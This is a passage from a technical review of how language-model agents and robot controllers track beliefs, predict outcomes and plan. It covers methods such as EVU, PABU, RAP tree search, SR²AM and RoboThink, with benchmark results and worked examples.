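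When the researchers added a description of the true state to the history, the agents corrected their beliefs and completed more of the tasks, so they could evidently use the information once it was stated plainly. However, the description might have included more than the one fact they had missed, and the extra information could explain some of the improvement. The 100 cases were also all failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent updates its belief correctly.

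### Written summaries

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), which follows the steps of a Bayesian update in words. The model writes an estimate of its last action's expected effect, compares this with the actual observation, and then writes a new summary of the state, which replaces the history in the next prompt. In their formula, the model's input already includes the new observation when it writes the estimate, so the estimate isn't a true prediction.

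They tested EVU on ALFWorld, VirtualHome (a simulated home) and ScienceWorld (a text game of school science experiments). EVU raised the success rate in every comparison, by an average of 3.3 percentage points when they added it to the prompts of a large model, DeepSeek V3.2, and 10.4 points when they trained small models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters to use it. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, the success rate of one 3-billion-parameter model that had learned from example runs rose from 13.7% to 45.3%. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 with ReAct prompts improved only from 47.6% to 49.8%.

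EVU's gains don't seem to come from generating more text. Prompting DeepSeek V3.2 to reflect several times used more reasoning tokens than EVU (153 vs. 138) but succeeded less often (46.3% vs. 49.8%). With the 3-billion-parameter model, EVU also reduced total tokens per task from 1,213 to 893, because the summary is shorter than the history and the agent took fewer turns.

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, keep a more selective record. Their method, Progress-Aware Belief Update, builds each belief from five parts:

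- the user's request
- the current stage of the task, such as finding the milk
- the actions the agent has already tried at this stage
- the actions now available
- any earlier observations that the model has chosen to keep

The agent needs to know more than its current stage, because if it knew only that it was looking for milk, it might open the same empty cupboard again. At each step, a single call to the model decides whether to keep the latest observation, estimates progress and chooses an action. The resulting belief is a record of the kept observations and estimated progress. Jiang and colleagues state that it is not a probability distribution over states.

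On eight environments from AgentGym, a benchmark suite for language agents, a model with 8 billion parameters trained in this way completed 81.0% of tasks. The best earlier model, ATLAS, completed 65.4%. The improvement is 15.6 percentage points, or 23.9% in relative terms, which is the figure given in the abstract. PABU took an average of 9.5 steps per task, compared with 13.0 for AgentEvol, another earlier model. PABU's largest gain over ATLAS was on ScienceWorld, where success rose from 42.0% to 85.5%, but it did worse than ATLAS in two environments.

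Much of this improvement may have nothing to do with beliefs. PABU also changes the training data: when an action in an example run did not advance the task, training replaces it with the next one that does. Jiang and colleagues separated the two effects on ALFWorld, using a smaller model:

| Belief | Training actions | Success | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Original | 48.5% | 1,672,162 |
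| Full history | Improved | 84.5% | 1,015,571 |
| PABU | Improved | 90.0% | 502,426 |

The new form of belief added 5.5 points, compared with 36 from better training actions. Its clearer benefit was halving the text the model had to read.

What an agent should remember also depends on the task. When the researchers removed parts of the record, they found that earlier guesses and their feedback were essential in the word game Wordle. In TextCraft, where an agent follows recipes to make items, past actions mattered less than past observations.

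#### Written memory for robots

A robot that works from camera images has a similar problem, because identical views can require different actions. For example, a radio in the robot's gripper looks much the same before and after the robot presses the radio's button. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a task description into movements. Such a model may choose its movements from the current view alone.

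*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) adds a second model, which keeps notes, to a vision-language-action model. The second model reads the instruction, the current image and its previous notes, then writes new notes and a short subtask, such as picking up the red radio. The vision-language-action model carries out the subtask. In its notes, the second model describes the current target in detail, then shortens the description to a brief past-tense statement once the robot has finished with that target. A general-purpose model helped create the training examples by writing notes for recorded demonstrations that people had divided into skills.

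Xu and colleagues compared this system with the vision-language-action model π0.5 alone. The figures are the average percentage of stages completed:

| Task | π0.5 | π0.5 with written memory |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a radio (simulated) | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Sorting one package (simulated) | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Sorting four packages (simulated) | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| Moving a block to a plate (real robot) | 62.5% | 66.3% |

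The memory mainly helped the robot keep its place in the task. In one run without it, the robot picked up the radio and went straight to putting it back on the table, without pressing the button. With memory, it recorded that the button came next. It still pressed the button in only 10% of trials, because memory can't make up for poor aim or the wrong amount of force.

They can help after a mistake. On the real robot, the system sometimes recorded that a grasp had failed, opened the gripper and tried again, although the researchers had not programmed a recovery routine. But the measured gain on that robot was tiny. Over 20 trials, the success rates for picking up, moving and placing the block each rose from 50% to 55%, or one extra success per stage. The simulated results have no confidence intervals.

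### Explicit probabilities

In a written summary, "probably on the left" could mean a probability of 0.6 or 0.97, and the best action in the tiger game depends on which is meant. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by having one model write separate claims about the world and give each a likelihood label from an ordered scale. A second model uses the labelled claims to choose actions, without reading the history. The researchers trained the two models together on one kind of text game, and the agent also did well on two other kinds. Its labels became more accurate as it gathered evidence.

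Chattopadhayay and Halder move the calculation out of the language model and into a separate program, the Belief-State Engine, which applies the two-step update using a known model of the environment. At each step, the language model receives the resulting probabilities and a fixed description of the states, actions and rewards, but never the history. It then chooses an action.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played 40 rounds of the tiger game in one test. The agent heard one growl before its first action. One comparison agent read only the latest growl, and another kept a written belief that it revised at each step.

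| Agent | Success | Average return | Average number of times it listened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest growl only | 80% | −12.00 | 0 |
| Written belief | 80% | −12.00 | 0 |
| Belief-State Engine | 95% | 3.06 | 1.45 |

Both comparison agents always opened a door after the first growl, which loses on average at a probability of 0.85. The written belief made no difference to what GPT-4o did. It usually listened again when it had the exact probabilities, although its prompt didn't mention the threshold of 0.9.

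This is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the engine's average return runs from −4.41 to 8.24, so it includes zero, although Chattopadhayay and Halder write that it does not. In a separate set of 25 rounds with the same settings, the engine succeeded only 84% of the time, with an average return of −9.23. They also ran only part of their planned experiment because of the cost. They left out ReAct, so they did not compare explicit probabilities with the full history in the tiger game, which is the comparison most needed to settle the dispute. A newer model might also have listened more without help.

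Removing parts of the engine gave the expected results. Without the correction step, the belief stayed at 0.5 and the agent listened until time ran out in 23 of 25 rounds. Removing the prediction step did not make the agent do worse, because listening does not move the tiger.

#### Beliefs the agent can query

The Belief-State Engine requires the language model to use the probabilities at every step, whereas Kumar and colleagues let it query them. Their belief-based world model tracks what the agent has seen and where unseen objects might be. In ALFWorld, it starts by giving every place where the game could put an object an equal probability. If a mug could be in any of five cabinets, each gets 0.2. When the agent finds one cabinet empty, the program sets that cabinet's probability to zero and raises the other four to 0.25. The agent can query the mug's location without using up a step, and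 receives a list of places with their probabilities.

They tested this with three language models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only part of a room. The full system also included a program that checks whether an action is possible before the agent takes it. This system improved on the plain agent in every case, either by completing more tasks or by taking fewer steps. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained little on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld because it could already complete most of their tasks. It gained much more on BabyAI, which was harder for it.

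The researchers ran two further tests to see where the benefit came from. In one, the program recorded what the agent had seen but gave no probabilities for objects the agent hadn't yet found. This helped in some cases, but the full belief worked better. In the other, they changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some places than others. An agent with only a list of possible places eventually completed about as many tasks as one that also had the probabilities, but it took longer because it didn't know where to look first.

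The belief also gave the agents information they would not otherwise have had. Kumar and colleagues wrote each belief by hand, using the game's rules for placing objects. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. Without the belief, it searched the fridge, counters, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove until it ran out of steps. With the belief, which listed the places where the game can put eggs, it found the egg after checking the more sensible places. A person who knew those rules could have put them in the prompt. The experiments show that accurate beliefs are useful, as the researchers intended, but they don't separate the value of holding a belief from the value of knowing the rules.

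### When an exact update is not possible

The main objection to explicit probabilities is that an exact update needs a known model of the environment, T and O, and a set of states small enough to list. The tiger game has two states, but a kitchen with ten objects that could each be in any of 20 places has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. The prediction step involves every pair of old and new states, so calculating it directly for the kitchen is infeasible.

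Chattopadhayay and Halder accept this limit and suggest standard approximations. A *particle filter* replaces the full distribution with a weighted sample of possible states. A *factored* belief stores separate probabilities for facts that don't depend on each other. If the ten objects move independently, the robot can keep 20 probabilities for each, or 200 numbers. Kumar and colleagues simplify further by tracking only the objects that matter for the task.

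A wrong model is harder to deal with. Suppose the player's hearing in the tiger game is only 65% accurate, but the program assumes 85%. After two growls from the same door, it calculates a 0.97 probability that the tiger is behind that door, when the correct figure is about 0.78. It therefore calculates an expected reward of 6.7 for opening the other door, when the correct value is about −15. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that none of their guarantees hold when the model is wrong. Even with a correct model, they guarantee only that the agent acts consistently on its belief, and the language model can still choose a bad action.

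The Belief-State Engine records any observation that is impossible under the model, so that a person can check the model. This does not reveal every error. For example, a robot may rule out a cupboard it has searched, and still rule it out after someone has put the cup back there.

When an agent is unsure of its model, it can treat the quantities it doesn't know as part of the hidden state. The tiger player could keep probabilities for several levels of hearing accuracy as well as for the two doors, but this would make the belief larger. The agent could also learn a model from experience, but its beliefs would then be only as good as that model. Jiang and colleagues chose to track progress because accurate models are hard to obtain across many tasks. Their agent can work in an environment whose states no one has listed, but it has no probability to compare with a threshold such as 0.9.

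## How the agent predicts outcomes and plans

The cup robot may believe that the cup is probably in the left-hand cupboard, but it still has to decide what to do. Many agents built on language models do this without simulating ahead, which is part of Hu and Shu's definition of planning. There are three main methods:

- **Writing a whole plan at once.** The language model writes every step, from driving to the cupboard to handing over the cup, before the robot moves.
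- **Choosing one action at a time.** The robot opens the cupboard, looks inside and only then picks its next action.
- **Searching through predicted outcomes.** The agent predicts where each of several actions would lead and compares the results before it acts.

A language model can write a whole plan in a single call, and Huang and colleagues' household planner was based on this idea. But a fixed plan can't be adjusted if a cupboard turns out to be empty, and it may include impossible steps. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, a language model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. Hu and Shu point out that in planning tasks, these steps typically list actions without the resulting states. A model that has written "pick up the cup" has no explicit record that the gripper is now full, so its next step may be to open a door with the same gripper.

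### Choosing one action at a time

SayCan, the kitchen robot from 2022, multiplies a language model's score for each skill by the skill's estimated chance of success:

p(progress) ∝ p(right next step | instruction) × p(success | current state)

Ahn and colleagues trained the function that produces the second score by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. Multiplying the scores assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

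Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and there is no sponge within the robot's reach. The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Skill | Right next step | Success from here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

"Pick up the sponge" has the highest language model score, but "find a sponge" has the highest score once the two scores are multiplied. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the language model's text as a completed step and scores every skill again. Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 tasks in a real kitchen and reported that including the second score nearly doubled performance.

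The language model in SayCan reads the instruction and the list of skills chosen so far, but not what happened when the robot tried them. If the robot drops the sponge, the text still lists "pick up the sponge" as done. *Inner Monologue*, by Wenlong Huang and colleagues, addressed this later in 2022 by adding feedback to the text. After a skill runs, a success detector can add whether it worked, and other programs can list the objects in view. The robot can also ask a person a question and add the answer. The language model reads these additions before it chooses the next skill, so it can retry a skill that failed.

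ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced the same year, uses a similar loop for agents that work with text. The language model writes a short passage of reasoning and an action, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt for the next round. To find out which of two films is older, the agent might write that it needs both release dates, search for one film, read the result and then search for the other.

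Current language agents still use such loops. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code around the language model a *harness*. The harness builds the prompts, calls the tools, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete.

Feedback lets an agent correct a mistake after making it. This is often enough when the mistake is a wasted web search, but it helps less when an action can't be undone or when a step that looks like progress blocks the rest of the task.

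### Searching with a language model

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a method that lets a language model look ahead by using it in two roles, each with its own prompt. The model proposes or scores actions as the agent, and predicts the next state from a state and an action as the world model. The search takes place entirely in text, before the agent acts in its environment.

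RAP organises these predictions with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that was also part of the Go program AlphaGo. The algorithm builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. It repeats four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current state, the algorithm moves down the tree, choosing an action at each state, until it reaches a state that has no branches yet.
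2. **Expansion.** It adds possible actions from that state, and the language model predicts where each one leads.
3. **Simulation.** It continues from there, taking the action with the highest immediate reward each time, until it reaches the goal or a limit on the number of steps.
4. **Back-propagation.** It uses the rewards along the path to update the estimated value of every action on that path.

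During selection, the algorithm chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(c) )

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited state s, and N(c) is the same count for the state c that the action leads to. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the constant w scales it. Without the bonus, the search could settle on the first action that worked fairly well and never find a better one.

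#### A three-block example

Red, blue and orange blocks stand separately on a table. The goal has two conditions: red on blue, and blue on orange. A robot arm can hold one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. The shortest solution has four moves: pick up blue, stack it on orange, pick up red, stack it on blue.

Stacking the red block on the blue one first satisfies a condition in two moves, but the arm then can't lift the blue block without removing the red one again. Hao and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought plan that failed in this way.

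The numbers in this example are invented and the scoring is simplified. Each path has at most four moves, and w is 2. A path scores 1 if it ends with one condition satisfied and 10 if it ends with both. An action's Q is the average score of the paths that have used it. For a first move that the search hasn't tried, Q is the language model's probability for that move, which is 0.6 for picking up red, 0.3 for blue and 0.1 for orange. An untried move counts as having one visit, to avoid dividing by zero.

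In the first iteration, the search follows the language model's preference and picks up red. It then stacks red on blue and uses its last two moves on orange, which doesn't help. The score is 1. The next two iterations also start with red and end with a score of 1. Before the fourth iteration, the formula gives:

| First move | Q | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up red | 1.0 | 3 | 1.21 | 2.21 |
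| Pick up blue | 0.3 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| Pick up orange | 0.1 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.20 |

The search now selects blue, although its estimated value is lower than red's. In the expansion phase, there are three possible moves with blue in the arm: put it down, stack it on red or stack it on orange. Only the last satisfies a goal condition, so the simulation takes it, then picks up red and stacks it on blue. Both goal conditions now hold and the score is 10. Back-propagation raises Q for picking up blue from 0.3 to 10 and gives the later moves on the path the same value. When the search ends, the program returns the highest-scoring path, which is the correct plan.

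#### How well RAP worked

Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, a set of stacking problems with up to five blocks. The reward combined the language model's log probability for each action with a score for the number of goal conditions satisfied. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) contrasts this with Retro-Search, which can score a partial solution only after continuing it to a final answer.

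The table shows the percentage of problems solved, grouped by the length of the shortest solution. LLaMA-33B is a small model by current standards.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten chains of thought | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

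Ten separate chains of thought did little better than one, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. Overall, RAP solved 64% of the problems, which was a third more problems than GPT-4 solved. Nearly all of this advantage was on the shorter problems, and the two were almost equal on six-step problems.

RAP also depended on more than the language model. An ordinary program listed the legal moves in each state, so RAP couldn't propose an illegal one, and the comparison with the goal was designed for this task. Search benefited from the language model's estimates of which moves were likely, but it also needed a reliable measure of progress. In a separate test, RAP solved 88% of problems when the reward included both the action probabilities and the goal comparison, 46% with only the action probabilities, 21% with only the goal comparison and 2% with neither.

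Hao and colleagues also applied RAP to school maths questions, defining an action as asking a smaller question and a state as the values worked out so far. RAP answered 51.6% of the questions correctly when it combined the answers from ten iterations, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten chains of thought. The gain was smaller than in Blocksworld.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

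Blocksworld also provides the best-known evidence that language models can't plan. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues included it in PlanBench, a benchmark described in the 2022 paper *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Hao and colleagues report that GPT-3 solved 1% of the Blocksworld problems in that work, while people solved 78%.

That result no longer describes the best models. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of PlanBench's 600 standard Blocksworld problems without an external search program, but only 52.8% when they replaced the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words. Familiar wording evidently still helped o1-preview, whereas a conventional planning program would do equally well on both versions because they have the same logical structure.

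More recent agents also succeed at tasks with many dependent steps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that a fairly small model, before any training as a world model, resolved 64.5% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. To fix each one, an agent has to find the relevant code, edit it and check that the change works. An agent that couldn't organise a sequence of actions would rarely succeed, though this isn't a pure test of planning, because the agent sees the result of each action.

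Early studies showed that a language model often produces an invalid plan when it writes the plan in a single pass, without working out the intermediate states. Putting the model inside a search program, as RAP does, has worked, and so has training it to reason at length. In block-stacking problems, a model that tracks where the blocks are as it reasons may be doing much the same as RAP, without a separate component for each part of the process.

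### Deciding when to simulate

Search takes a lot of computation. In the three-block example, the first iteration alone would need ten next-state predictions, because the world model predicts the result of every legal move along the path. The cup robot doesn't need to search like this if the cup is already in view and nothing is in the way.

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a model to decide when to plan. Their system, SR²AM, divides the work into three parts, all of which are stages in the text that one language model generates:

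- The *configurator* decides whether to make a new plan, continue the existing one or act without planning.
- The *planner* writes the current state, a proposed action and the state it expects to follow, and may continue for several steps.
- The *actor* does the detailed reasoning and takes the action, such as a web search or a calculation in Python.

The training examples for the larger of two versions came from records of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning and acting on tasks. A language model marked the turns where planning was needed and rewrote the plans as alternating states and actions. Plans for web browsing, where outcomes are hard to predict, were cut to at most two steps. After learning from 10,787 examples, the larger version was trained by reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers.

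The finished model has 30 billion parameters and averaged 71.3% on 11 benchmarks covering maths, science, data tables and web research. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 20 times larger, averaged 73.2% with the same tools, and GPT-5.4 averaged 78.3%. MiroThinker, an agent of similar size, averaged 74.2% but used about twice as many reasoning tokens as SR²AM.

Reinforcement learning made the plans 22.8% longer on average, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only two percentage points. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model learned to plan further ahead rather than more often. Even after training, about 71% of turns had a plan of only one step, 15% had a plan of two or more steps, and about 14% had no plan.

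It's less clear how much the simulated states contributed. Deng and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the training examples and measured the results before reinforcement learning:

| Training examples | Correct answers | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full SR²AM | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans without predicted states | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| A plan at every turn | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| Plans without free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
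| DeepSeek's original reasoning | 65.3% | 3,844 |

Replacing the states and actions with unstructured text lowered the score by 1.4 points, on a sample of 330 questions that each model answered three times. A gap that small could be chance. Copying DeepSeek's original reasoning worked almost as well as the full system and used fewer tokens. Removing the free-form reasoning lowered the score by almost 20 points. Choosing when to plan did save tokens compared with planning at every turn.

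The evidence for SR²AM is stronger after reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues trained a smaller version and, for comparison, the same base model with ordinary, unstructured reasoning. After 400 training steps, SR²AM answered 56.2% of questions correctly, compared with 47.6% for the other model, and used 34.1% fewer tokens. But SR²AM had also learned from worked examples beforehand. In a separate comparison using examples from the same teacher model, the structured examples gave an advantage of 1.2 to 3.5 points. Deng and colleagues did not check how often the predicted states were correct, so the gains may come partly from more orderly reasoning rather than accurate simulation.

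### World models learned from experience

RAP and SR²AM rely mainly on a language model's existing knowledge of how the world works, which is little help with unfamiliar games or software.

#### A rulebook written by the agent

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes an agent that starts a game without the rules and is told only which actions are available. It receives a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. Before each move, a language model with 4 billion parameters assesses the current position, predicts the immediate result of each possible action and chooses the action with the best predicted result. In one Minesweeper game with four cells still hidden, the model inferred that three contained mines and won by opening the fourth.

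Between games, the model reads the record of what happened and revises two documents. The first is a rulebook that describes how the game works, which the model uses to make predictions. The second is a playbook of strategic advice, such as not opening cells at random. The rules were updated once every five games, and the model itself was also trained with reinforcement learning.

On small grids, the agent succeeded 54% of the time on Minesweeper, 97% on Frozen Lake (crossing a grid with holes) and 84% on Sokoban (pushing a box to a target). An untrained model given the correct rules succeeded 26% of the time on Minesweeper and 79% on Frozen Lake. The agent's model had also been trained, so this comparison doesn't show that the agent's rules were better than the correct ones.

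Two further tests give better evidence for the rulebook. On Minesweeper, an agent without a rulebook barely improved, and an agent that wrote its rules but never revised them improved at first and then got worse. Wang and colleagues also took a model trained on Frozen Lake and tested it on Minesweeper without further training, where it reached 46.9% by learning only through revisions to its documents.

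A person can read the rulebook and find its mistakes. For example, one of the agent's Minesweeper rules is that a winning board has no hidden cells left, which is wrong because the mines have to stay hidden. Another rule in the same rulebook gives the correct condition, that the player has opened every safe cell. The agent could therefore play fairly well even though its world model contradicted itself.

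#### A language model trained to predict

Qwen-AgentWorld trains a language model specifically to predict what an environment will return. The training data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including search engines, computer terminals and Android phones. The model learned first from recorded interactions and general reference material, then from examples with written reasoning, and finally through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions.

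Good predictions can require several steps of reasoning. In one example, an agent requests data from a web server on its own machine and passes the reply to a program that formats it. The model has to infer that the server never started because the software needed to run it is missing, so the request will return nothing and the formatting program will report a particular error.

The Qwen team compared predictions with real results on 2,170 test cases. Another language model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The model it was trained from averaged 54.7, which suggests that the training worked. Search engine results were the hardest to predict, with a best score of 37.8, because they depend on facts that no model can fully memorise.

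A model like this can serve as a practice environment for another agent. Researchers had it simulate search engines for invented worlds, such as a future in which 430 people have moved to Mars. Because the worlds were invented, the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to learn to search. The simulator also left complete answers out of its short search results, which taught the agent to open pages and read them. On WideSearch, a test that uses the real web, this practice raised the agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after practice with a live search engine.

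Simulated practice doesn't always help. An agent's score on a test of software tools fell slightly, from 32.4% to 31.5%, when the simulator received no specific instructions about the environment's hidden state and how to respond. With such instructions, the score rose to 36.1%.

The same training can also improve the agent directly. The team trained a model to predict the results of actions, then tested it as an agent without further practice at acting. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. In turns where the agent had written down what it expected to happen, its predictions were correct 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% afterwards.

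In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the address. Before the training, the agent wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it tried variations of this until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients and completed the task. The agent made this prediction in its ordinary reasoning, without tree search or a separate world model. This is consistent with a theorem, covered in a later section, that sufficiently general agents must have learned a world model.

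### How prediction errors compound

An agent that looks several steps ahead uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. If every prediction has the same probability p of being correct, and errors are independent, the probability that all n predictions are correct is pⁿ. The first row below uses the 78.3% from Qwen-AgentWorld as an illustration:

| Accuracy of each prediction | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
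|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.3% | 78% | 29% | 9% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Real errors aren't independent. Some are harmless, such as a wrong timestamp in a terminal, but others make every later prediction worse. If the cup robot wrongly predicts that it will be holding the cup after a grasp, its predictions about carrying and delivering the cup will be wrong too.

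A wrong prediction can also take the model into situations unlike those it learned from. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this problem for policies that imitate recorded behaviour, where a small error leads to an unfamiliar situation in which another error is more likely. The same reasoning applies to a world model that learned from real states but has to make further predictions from its own earlier ones.

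Search can make prediction errors more harmful, because it looks for the path with the highest predicted reward, and a path may score well only because of an error. In the three-block problem, suppose the world model wrongly allows the arm to lift blue with red still on top. The search could stack red on blue and then move both onto orange. This impossible plan satisfies both conditions in four moves and scores 10, the same as the correct plan. RAP avoids this particular error because ordinary code lists the legal moves.

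There is less direct evidence on how quickly errors grow in language world models. The Qwen team tested single predictions that followed a real history, so its scores don't measure how well a model predicts when it continues from its own output for many steps. Hao and colleagues found that RAP's success rate with a larger model, Llama-2 70B, fell from 76% on four-step Blocksworld problems to 9% on twelve-step problems. Prediction errors may have contributed, but longer problems also have far more possible paths, and the search ran for only ten iterations.

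The standard remedy is to plan several steps ahead, take only the first action, observe the result and plan again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. In Zhu's version, the agent chooses the next H actions to minimise

E[ dist(z_{t+H}, z_goal) ]

where z_{t+H} is the predicted state after H steps, in a compressed form, and dist measures how far it is from the goal. After one action, a real observation replaces the first prediction, so errors have less chance to build up. The cup robot might plan the whole trip to the table, for example, but check its gripper after the grasp and plan again if it is empty.

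Replanning can't repair an irreversible mistake. In Sokoban, the player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. The agent has to foresee that result before it pushes.

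## What these agents achieve when they work alone

SayCan could only choose from skills its designers had already trained, such as picking up a sponge. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which produces movements directly. Robots with VLAs can now complete some household tasks that take several minutes, although most of the evidence comes from simulation.

### How a vision-language-action model works

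A VLA takes the images, the task and the robot's joint positions as input and returns a *chunk*, a short series of movement commands. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and requests the next chunk.

Many teams build on π0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe its two parts: a vision-language model that reads the images, and a smaller network, the *action expert*, that produces the movements. The action expert learns from recorded demonstrations by a method called *flow matching*:

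1. The training program takes a demonstrated chunk, a, and a chunk of random numbers, ε.
2. It mixes them to get tε + (1 − t)a, where t is between 0 and 1.
3. The network sees the mixture and the images, and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the demonstration to the noise.

To produce a movement, the network starts from pure noise and moves toward the right command in small steps. For example, if the right command for one joint is 0.4 and the random starting number is −1.0, the direction from the command to the noise is −1.4. Subtracting a twentieth of this, twenty times, takes the number from −1.0 to 0.4.

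The random start is useful because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrations reach around the left of a vase and half around the right, a network that learned the average would steer the robot into the vase. With flow matching, the robot can take either route, depending on the random starting numbers.

VLAs need a lot of training data. In *From Foundation to Application*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 50,000 hours of recordings from 20 types of robot and 10,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. To combine data from different bodies, they describe every position and movement with the same 55 numbers, and fill in the unused ones when a robot has, say, only one arm.

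A VLA fits Hu and Shu's definition of an agent model only loosely. It has a goal, but usually no separate belief or world model, and it doesn't search for the best plan. A *world action model* comes closer, because it predicts future video frames together with the movements. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot controller built on one. The controller generates five candidate chunks, then averages them or picks the one most similar to the rest. It doesn't look for the best predicted future, which RAP does.

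### Adding a planner above the policy

A VLA may manage each grasp and still lose track of its progress through a long task. Written notes can help, as the section on beliefs described. Another option is to use a separate model for the planning.

*Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot refilling a kettle. A vision-language model looks at the current image and lists which steps the robot has finished and which remain. It also draws a path on the image to show where the gripper should go next, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model follows the path. If the robot fails to pick up the cup, the next image shows the cup still on the table, so the vision-language model still lists that step as remaining.

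A planner may add little to a VLA until the code connecting them works well. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHVLA*, tested the VLA π0.5 on simulated tasks with several stages. It succeeded 20.0% of the time alone and 25.0% with an initial planning layer. Language models then studied recordings of the robot's attempts and rewrote the connecting code, including the rules for when to move on to the next stage. Success on held-out tasks rose to 55.8%, with π0.5 unchanged.

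#### RoboThink

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, use the upper layer to diagnose problems. A reasoning agent, normally Claude Opus 5.5, watches the robot while a separate policy controls it. The agent sees recent images and a table that compares the commanded movements with the actual ones. It checks the robot after each of the first three chunks and then every four chunks, and can reach the policy in two ways:

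- **The instruction channel** tells the policy what to do. If the user says "the stove needs to be on now", the agent rewrites this as "turn on the stove". If the robot has started the wrong task, it reverses its own movements with the gripper open and then begins the right one.
- **The feedback channel** tells the policy how to move. If a fault keeps pulling the arm to the left, the agent might write "push right, slightly".

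The reversal is necessary because a policy can usually follow an instruction only from a familiar position. The feedback channel needs training, because an ordinary policy has never seen text like "push right, slightly". Zhang and colleagues ran the policy with faults in its movements and corrected each planned chunk:

corrected chunk = planned chunk − agent's estimate of the fault

The policy learned to produce the corrected chunk when given the agent's feedback. In about half of the examples, the training program swapped in feedback about a different fault and changed the correct movement to match, so the policy couldn't infer the movement from the images alone and had to use the text.

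The main tests used nine tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

| Situation | Success without the agent | Success with RoboThink |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 96% | 89% |
| The same fault in every episode | 9% | 87% |
| A different random fault in each episode | 42% | 84% |
| Robot told to do the wrong task | 0% | 96% |
| User changes the task after three chunks | 7% | 91% |

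When there was a fault, RoboThink took a median of 55 seconds per success and used about 8,000 tokens per episode. GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot by itself through code, succeeded 78% and 84% of the time with the two kinds of fault, but it took 2.1 minutes per success and used 1.2 million tokens per episode. On 50 simulated two-arm tasks, RoboThink raised success from 12% to 74% with the constant fault and from 31% to 56% with random ones.

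Most of the gain seems to come from the agent's diagnosis. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the agent's estimate of the fault from the original policy's commands, success on LIBERO was 84% and 93%. Unlike the trained channel, this shortcut works only if the designer knows how the commands are represented and what form the fault takes. The agent can also do harm when nothing is wrong, because it sometimes reports a fault that isn't there.

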